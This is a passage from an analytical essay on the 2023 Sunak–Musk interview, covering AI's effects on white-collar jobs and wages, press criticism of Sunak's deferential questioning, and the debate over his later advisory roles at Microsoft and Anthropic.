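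Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that a basic income could help people unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as young people with little work history. She said a tax on the businesses that gain from AI would also slow its adoption and give workers time to find other jobs. But she feared that the winners would later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. If so, it would be easier to agree on the tax before anyone knows who the winners are.

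According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff, and that a monthly payment does not give them this advantage. His proposal also addresses Sunak's worry about meaning better than a payment would if the jobs are worth doing, but if AI could do them more cheaply, governments would be paying people just to keep them busy.

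### What has happened to jobs

Irwin and Brown report a November 2026 estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The estimate came from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining. There were about 31.9 million such jobs, against 33.4 million on the earlier trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts at entry level was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average.

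They cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates had risen and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. The timing supports their caution. The Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) dates the first losses in the main white-collar sectors to late 2022, about when OpenAI released ChatGPT and before many companies could have reorganised around it. AI could have deepened a slump that began for other reasons.

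Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, looked for the effect more directly in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. Using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, they compared 321 American occupations before and after 2023. In the occupations that used AI most, real wage growth declined by 6.7 per cent relative to the others, but they detected no effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. As in the teaching example, the job survives but the pay suffers, though here the effect is far smaller. The employment result also makes it harder to blame AI for most of the 1.5 million missing jobs, because one would expect the occupations using AI most to have lost the most workers. However, their data stop in 2025, and companies have adopted much more capable systems since then.

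Rogelberg cites a January 2026 Morgan Stanley report that put Britain's net job losses from AI at 8 per cent over 12 months, the worst of the countries it covered. The figure came from a survey of companies already using AI, which were reporting on their own staff. Britain as a whole lost nothing like 8 per cent of its jobs, which would be well over two million.

Forecasts differ just as widely. In September 2026 *The National* reported on three levels of disruption that Anthropic had outlined, and said AI could remove one in five American white-collar jobs within four years (Jassem, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, 2026). A week later the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, in *Workforce in motion* (2026), expect about 11 million workers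 to need a new occupation. Only about one in seven of them could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. If this forecast is correct, Sunak was right that new work would appear and education would matter, but "retraining people at any point in their career" would be an enormous task.

### Musk's later predictions

Musk later told an investment forum in Washington, in November 2025, that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. He has also said that money will become irrelevant and that robots will outnumber people. At Davos in January 2026, he called AI and robotics the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living. Saying that work will be optional promises more than saying that no job will be needed, because people whose work is no longer needed may still badly need the wage. Work would be optional only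 if they also received the high income.

In late September 2026 Musk spoke at a White House event on AI and again predicted an age of abundance with universal high income. He said that money might "not even matter" one day, but advised young people to study the arts, sciences and engineering so that they would know what to ask of AI and robots, according to Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*. He was now much more reassuring about jobs. Hilotin, in *Elon Musk*, reports that he argued AI would transform work but increase the demand for human labour. Kanchwala, in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, adds that he expected jobs to evolve rather than disappear, and compared AI with earlier changes in technology. When Sunak had made the same comparison at Lancaster House, Musk had replied that this time no job would be needed. He could hold both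 views if demand for workers rises for some years and then falls.

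## Criticism of the interview and the government's defence

Many British journalists were more struck by Sunak's manner than by Musk's predictions. Sam Coates, Sky News's deputy political editor, called the interview "one of the maddest events I've ever covered" and complained of "40 minutes of softball questions", according to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*. Matt Chorley of the Times asked why the prime minister was sitting there like Gloria Hunniford, a veteran chat-show host. Some of the harshest critics thought the AI Safety Summit itself had gone well.

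### Whether Sunak was too deferential

The New Statesman writer called the interview "fawning" and, when Sunak took off his jacket, half expected him to polish Musk's shoes with it. *Excited schoolboy Sunak gushes as mentor Musk warns of humanoid robot catastrophe* (O'Grady, 2023) compared Sunak to a head boy who had written to a famous speaker on the off chance and could not believe the man had turned up. A columnist in The New European thought the interview demeaned Sunak's office, and could not imagine Margaret Thatcher interviewing the chairman of British Airways or Tony Blair hosting a televised chat with Richard Branson.

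Sunak's politeness was normal for a host and would not matter much if he had asked good questions. Before the audience joined in, he asked why Musk worried about AI, what governments should do, whether officials could learn fast enough, whether to trust China, how to treat open models, what would happen to jobs and purpose, and what excited Musk most. A minister working on AI policy would want to know all of this, but Sunak was asking for Musk's opinions. He asked Musk to justify his own actions only in his last question before the audience's turn, which was about community notes.

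Sunak questioned Musk only gently about moderation on X. In the Dailymotion video, he called the move away from human moderators "an interesting change" and asked why Musk thought it worked better. Musk answered that any censor has some bias, and that whoever appoints the censors controls the information. This is a serious argument, but Sunak could have asked how well the replacement worked. The New Statesman noted critics' claims that community notes had let Russia suppress reporting on the war in Ukraine. PoliticsHome reported that a European Commission study that year had found that X had the highest ratio of disinformation posts of any large platform. Sunak called the system "the wisdom of the crowds". O'Grady complained that he also let Musk present X as a site devoted to truth.

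*Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along* (Newsio, 2023), an analysis from Sky, lists other subjects that Sunak avoided. Musk could use Starlink to offer Gaza the internet access that Israel had denied it, and could help or restrain Ukraine's war effort. His business decisions could therefore conflict with British foreign policy. Sunak could reasonably have left these subjects out of a conversation about AI.

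Sunak's silence about xAI is harder to excuse. He told Musk that governments should test models before release, and xAI was part of the testing agreement and about to release its first model. In the Metacast transcript, Sunak says that Demis Hassabis and his colleagues at Google DeepMind should not be "marking their own homework", and that someone independent has to do it. But he did not ask Musk, the head of a rival AI company, when the government could test xAI's model.

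Sunak also barely challenged Musk's idea of AI friends. Musk said such a friend could read everything you had ever done and might know you better than you know yourself. Sunak found the answer surprising and "really interesting", and compared it with therapy by phone. He did not ask who would hold the information. Musk himself raised another problem, that somebody might switch the friend off.

Evans, objecting from the right, asked why a prime minister was asking "a foreign billionaire to pre-empt parliament" by shaping British regulation. His objection goes too far, because ministers and parliamentary committees often ask company heads for advice and need not follow it. But people who take such advice usually ask what the adviser stands to gain. Evans also noticed that Musk became "animated and specific" about fake accounts on X. Musk gave a more useful answer to this practical question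 about his own business than to the questions about the future of humanity. He said bots could be an "insurmountable problem" within a year, because they could now pass the tests meant to catch them, and that he would charge users a small fee to make running a billion of them too expensive.

Sunak pushed back a little. He told Musk that he hoped government could do better than issue warnings, and that work gave people meaning. When Musk described robots that turn unfriendly after a software update, Sunak replied, "You're not selling this." He also asked whether China could be trusted, but he had just said that people criticised him for inviting it, so the question sounded like a request for support. Musk called China's presence essential but did not really say whether to trust it, and Sunak moved on.

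The New European columnist thought the podcaster Joe Rogan had got much more out of Musk that week, including the view that AI is "more dangerous than a nuclear bomb". Rogan had 2 hours and 41 minutes, about four times as long as Sunak, and was not trying to promote a summit. Freddy Gray was milder in The Spectator Australia's *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi* (2023). He found the event hard to enjoy but also hard to hate, and thought the talk "essentially banal", the kind of conversation everyone had been having about AI all year. He regretted that Musk's remarks on truth did not lead to a discussion of the morals people should build into intelligent machines. Judging by the questions, Gray is right that little of it was shocking, but a prime minister with 40 minutes of Musk's time could have got more out of him.

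### Whether Musk should have had the platform

Other critics objected before the interview took place. Tania Duarte, co-founder of We and AI, a non-profit that promotes understanding of AI, told PoliticsHome that she first thought the Downing Street video was a joke. She said the government was handing "the seat of democracy" to a private firm. She also thought Musk was a poor authority on safety, because his main AI work had been on self-driving cars, which were years late and, in her view, not safe. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said that a prime minister interested in serious policymaking "would have invited different people".

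In *PM Sunak Debases Himself, His Country with Desperate Musk Chat*, Clara Maguire, director of the campaigning journalism group The Citizens, said X was full of antisemitism, extremism and election disinformation, some of it made with AI, and that Musk should be "called to the stage to explain himself", not "elevated as the PM's equal". Unlike Duarte and Stilgoe, who objected to the choice of guest, Maguire objected to how Sunak would treat him, and tougher questions would have partly addressed her complaint.

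In a Savanta poll for PoliticsHome, 55 per cent of the British public said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, so the critics' concern about corporate power was widely shared. But the figure refers to the industry as a whole, and people who dislike its influence might still want to hear a prime minister question one of its leaders in public.

PoliticsHome also spoke to MPs who thought the government had to deal with Musk. A Conservative backbencher compared him to China, saying the only thing worse than talking to him was not talking to him. A Labour shadow minister agreed that Musk was too powerful in the field to ignore, but called a question-and-answer session that promoted X and Sunak's career "sycophantic and desperate".

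The shadow minister's distinction matters because Sunak had another way to engage with Musk, and used it. The official list of his meetings in ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025), on a job he later took, includes one with Tesla, SpaceX and X on 2 November 2023 about the development of AI, its safety and regulation, and "the technology ecosystem". The government could talk to Musk in that meeting, so the public interview needed another reason. It might have been to let voters hear him, or to have a famous businessman tell other founders that regulation was acceptable, which Musk's remarks about a referee helped to do.

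Stilgoe conceded that the government had listened to early complaints about the summit's narrow range of voices. The summit's guest list had 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from the technology industry. Even so, CSIS noted that most civil society groups in town met separately at the British Library because they were not on the list. The Lancaster House event had no such mixture on stage or among the guests who asked questions.

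### Whether the interview overshadowed the summit

Stacey (2023), in *Labour accuses Sunak of angling for a post-No 10 job*, reported that critics also accused Sunak of letting Musk take attention away from the summit and of looking weak in the face of corporate power. The New European's *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk has damaged what remains of his reputation* argued that Sunak had been about to record a rare success. It said the mix of guests was better than expected and inviting both America and China seemed to have paid off, but complained that Sunak then added Musk.

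The coverage partly supports this. The Week published a list of five things "we learned from AI summit", and four of them came from the Lancaster House conversation: the odd format, the end of jobs, the dangerous robots and Sunak's admiration for Silicon Valley. Only the fifth was about what governments had done at Bletchley. However, ordinary readers might have paid little attention to a declaration about frontier AI anyway, and some may have heard of the summit only because of Musk. Sky's analysis called his attendance at the summit "undoubtedly a coup".

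The interview did not undo anything the governments had agreed at the summit. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill judged that two weeks earlier the summit's results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, called getting China and the United States to sign the same statement on frontier AI a major achievement.

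These are good answers to the claim that the summit failed, but people who praised the summit did not praise the interview. Gill called the conversation "oddly deferential" and asked whether Downing Street really needed to give Musk so much control over the framing. Michael Frank, writing for CSIS, called the summit a substantive contribution to AI governance, "perhaps unlike the Musk-Sunak conversation". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had attended the summit's first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the summit "a very good idea" and "very well executed", but said the interview was a "silly decision" that would give satirists material for years.

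Martin also worried about a more serious kind of distraction. He recalled that governments had once warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single catastrophic attack, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and foreign states steal data every day. He feared that talk of human extinction would have the same effect on AI policy. The Citizens made a similar complaint about the summit's agenda, as did the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, though more diplomatically. In a speech in London, she asked whether it is not "existential for him" when an old person loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

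The interview fits this criticism only in part. Musk talked about superintelligence and robots that chase people, but Sunak brought up jobs because the public asked him about them, and both men spent time on schools and on X. Sunak asked no questions about algorithms that treat people unfairly, an existing problem that Harris gave as an example.

### The suggestion that Sunak wanted a technology job

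Before the interview, people at an event at the British Library were speculating about Sunak's next career. One told PoliticsHome that Sunak was "lining himself up with the tech bros" for when he lost the election. In *When Rishi met Elon*, a comment piece for the Independent, Moore (2023) asked whether the conversation could get him the big technology job he was "clearly clamouring for". The London Economic reported that unnamed insiders afterwards described the Musk event as "the most extravagant job interview in history".

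Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, made the same charge. He said Sunak had a chance to lead the global discussion of AI regulation but was distracted by thoughts of his next job, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Looking for a Job After Retirement?*, which credits the Guardian. Citing Marina Hyde's Guardian column of 3 November, Gill also mentioned the idea that Sunak might follow Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who had gone to Meta. Gill did not say whether he believed it. He was more interested in why anyone would think Silicon Valley a suitable next step for a former British prime minister, and saw that view as a sign of the country's reduced standing.

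The New European, which attacked the "toadying interview", did not believe that Sunak was seeking a future job in technology. It argued that looking too keen in public puts employers off, that Musk was too erratic to return a favour, and that other technology bosses would not want one of Musk's fans. It thought the simplest explanation was that Sunak badly wanted to meet him. The New Statesman guessed that Sunak was more concerned with keeping his current job and hoped Musk would rally right-wing voters through X, as Rupert Murdoch had through his newspapers.

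The charge looked stronger in October 2025, when it became public that Sunak would be a paid senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which reviewed former ministers' proposed jobs, had considered whether either post might look like a reward. It concluded that nobody could reasonably think he had taken specific decisions in office with the Microsoft job in mind. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post says that he had met the company only once, at a round table, and that the role could not reasonably be seen as a reward.

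The committee still attached conditions. For two years after he left office in July 2024, Sunak could not lobby the British government for either company or start any contact with it on their behalf. He could not use privileged information from his time in government at all. He told the committee that he would give his pay from both jobs to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

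ACOBA's letters do not clear Sunak of the charge, because the committee examined government decisions that might have helped Microsoft and Anthropic, not why he wanted to interview Musk, and it relied partly on his own account. But the jobs are weak evidence against him. Both companies compete with Musk's, and Microsoft was the largest investor in OpenAI, which Musk had left, so praising Musk in public was unlikely to impress either of them. Sunak also told the committee that Anthropic contacted him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition in November 2024, a year after the interview.

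His interest in technology could also explain both the interview and the jobs. A former financier who had invested in technology companies would probably have been eager to meet Musk in 2023 and to advise AI companies in 2025, even if he had not been planning the jobs at the time of the interview. He also took jobs outside the technology industry. ACOBA's official list, *Sunak, Rishi*, includes the bank Goldman Sachs, a speakers' agency, the Hoover Institution at Stanford, and the Blavatnik School in Oxford, where Martin teaches.

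A more modest version of the complaint does not depend on his motives. ACOBA noted that some of Sunak's policies might be seen as "indirectly beneficial" to the technology sector and Microsoft, and that his close contact with the industry mattered to its decision. Voters may reasonably dislike a system in which a prime minister sets policy for an industry and joins it soon afterwards, even if he never thought about the job while in office.

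### The remark about a regular pay cheque

Labour's other attack was about money. Jonathan Ashworth, a Labour frontbencher, called Sunak "out of touch" for praising people who give up a regular pay cheque to start companies. He said the public was enduring the worst cost-of-living crisis in memory while Sunak was telling Musk he wished they would give up their jobs "and be ready to fail". The Independent put the accusation in its headline.

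This exaggerates what Sunak said. He was talking about people who might start a company, not telling everyone with a job to leave it. Alice Bentinck had asked how Britain could produce more founders, and Sunak was agreeing with Musk's answer that it needed a change of mindset. He said founders have "got to be comfortable failing" and admitted that such a change was "a tricky cultural thing to do overnight".

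The New European made a better objection. People can afford to give up a salary if they have savings or a family to fall back on, and the paper accused Sunak's government of repeatedly cutting the welfare that everyone else would depend on. The fear of failure, which Sunak treated as a matter of culture, may be good judgement for someone with rent to pay and no savings. A government that wanted more founders from ordinary backgrounds would have to consider what happens to them when their companies fail, as most do, and Sunak's answer did not address this.

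### What Sunak and his ministers replied

Sunak had given his main defence of Musk's presence at Bletchley in his BBC interview on 1 November. He pointed to Musk's long record of investing in AI and warning about it, and said Musk was "not the only one that's here", since all the major AI companies had sent people. He added that many of their chief executives were asking governments to get involved. This is a good reason to have had Musk there, but it makes the next evening's event harder to explain, because none of the other chief executives got a public interview with the prime minister.

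The interview came up in the Commons on 15 November, when Keir Starmer, then the Labour leader, mocked Sunak for sacking his home secretary and bringing back David Cameron in a reshuffle. Listing Sunak's failed attempts to revive his government, Starmer said that Sunak had even found time to "fanboy" Musk, but he made no argument about AI. The Independent's *Starmer accuses Sunak of 'fanboying' over Elon Musk in heated exchange* includes the clip, and Mediaite's *Labour Leader Keir Starmer Mocks Elon Musk 'Fan Boy' Prime Minister* quotes the passage with the word misheard as "Fatboy".

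Earlier that day, technology ministers had defended the summit in terms much like Sunak's. John Whittingdale called the Bletchley Declaration the world's first agreement on the risks of frontier AI, according to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament. When the Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked why the King's Speech had no AI bill, Saqib Bhatti said that the government needed to understand the risks before legislating and that other countries were "looking to us to lead the way". Greg Clark asked again whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes, a week after officials had failed to tell him. Bhatti expressed confidence in a government taskforce and offered him a meeting.

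On 22 November, when advertisers were leaving X after Musk had endorsed an antisemitic post, Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, asked Sunak about the interview. Zeichner said the world had "cringed" at Sunak's "fawning welcome" and asked what Sunak had thought he might learn from a man who had put a successful company into "a death spiral". In his reply, recorded in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023), Sunak said he found it extraordinary that the MP for Cambridge, "of all places", did not understand how much technology companies mattered to economic growth. He said other countries had seen Britain "playing a lead in defining the regulations and approach" for AI, which he said would change how everyone lives.

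Sunak had a fair point about Cambridge, which has many technology companies, and about the summit, where Britain had led. His claim about "regulations" was weaker, since the testing agreement was voluntary and the government had just decided not to bring in a bill. The New European, in a sketch of the session, said flatly that he was wrong. His answer could persuade someone who thought the government should not court technology companies at all, but it would not have persuaded Gill or Martin, who admired the summit and still thought the interview a mistake. It also did not address the complaint that he had asked Musk so little about Musk's own companies, or answer Zeichner's question about what he expected to learn from Musk.
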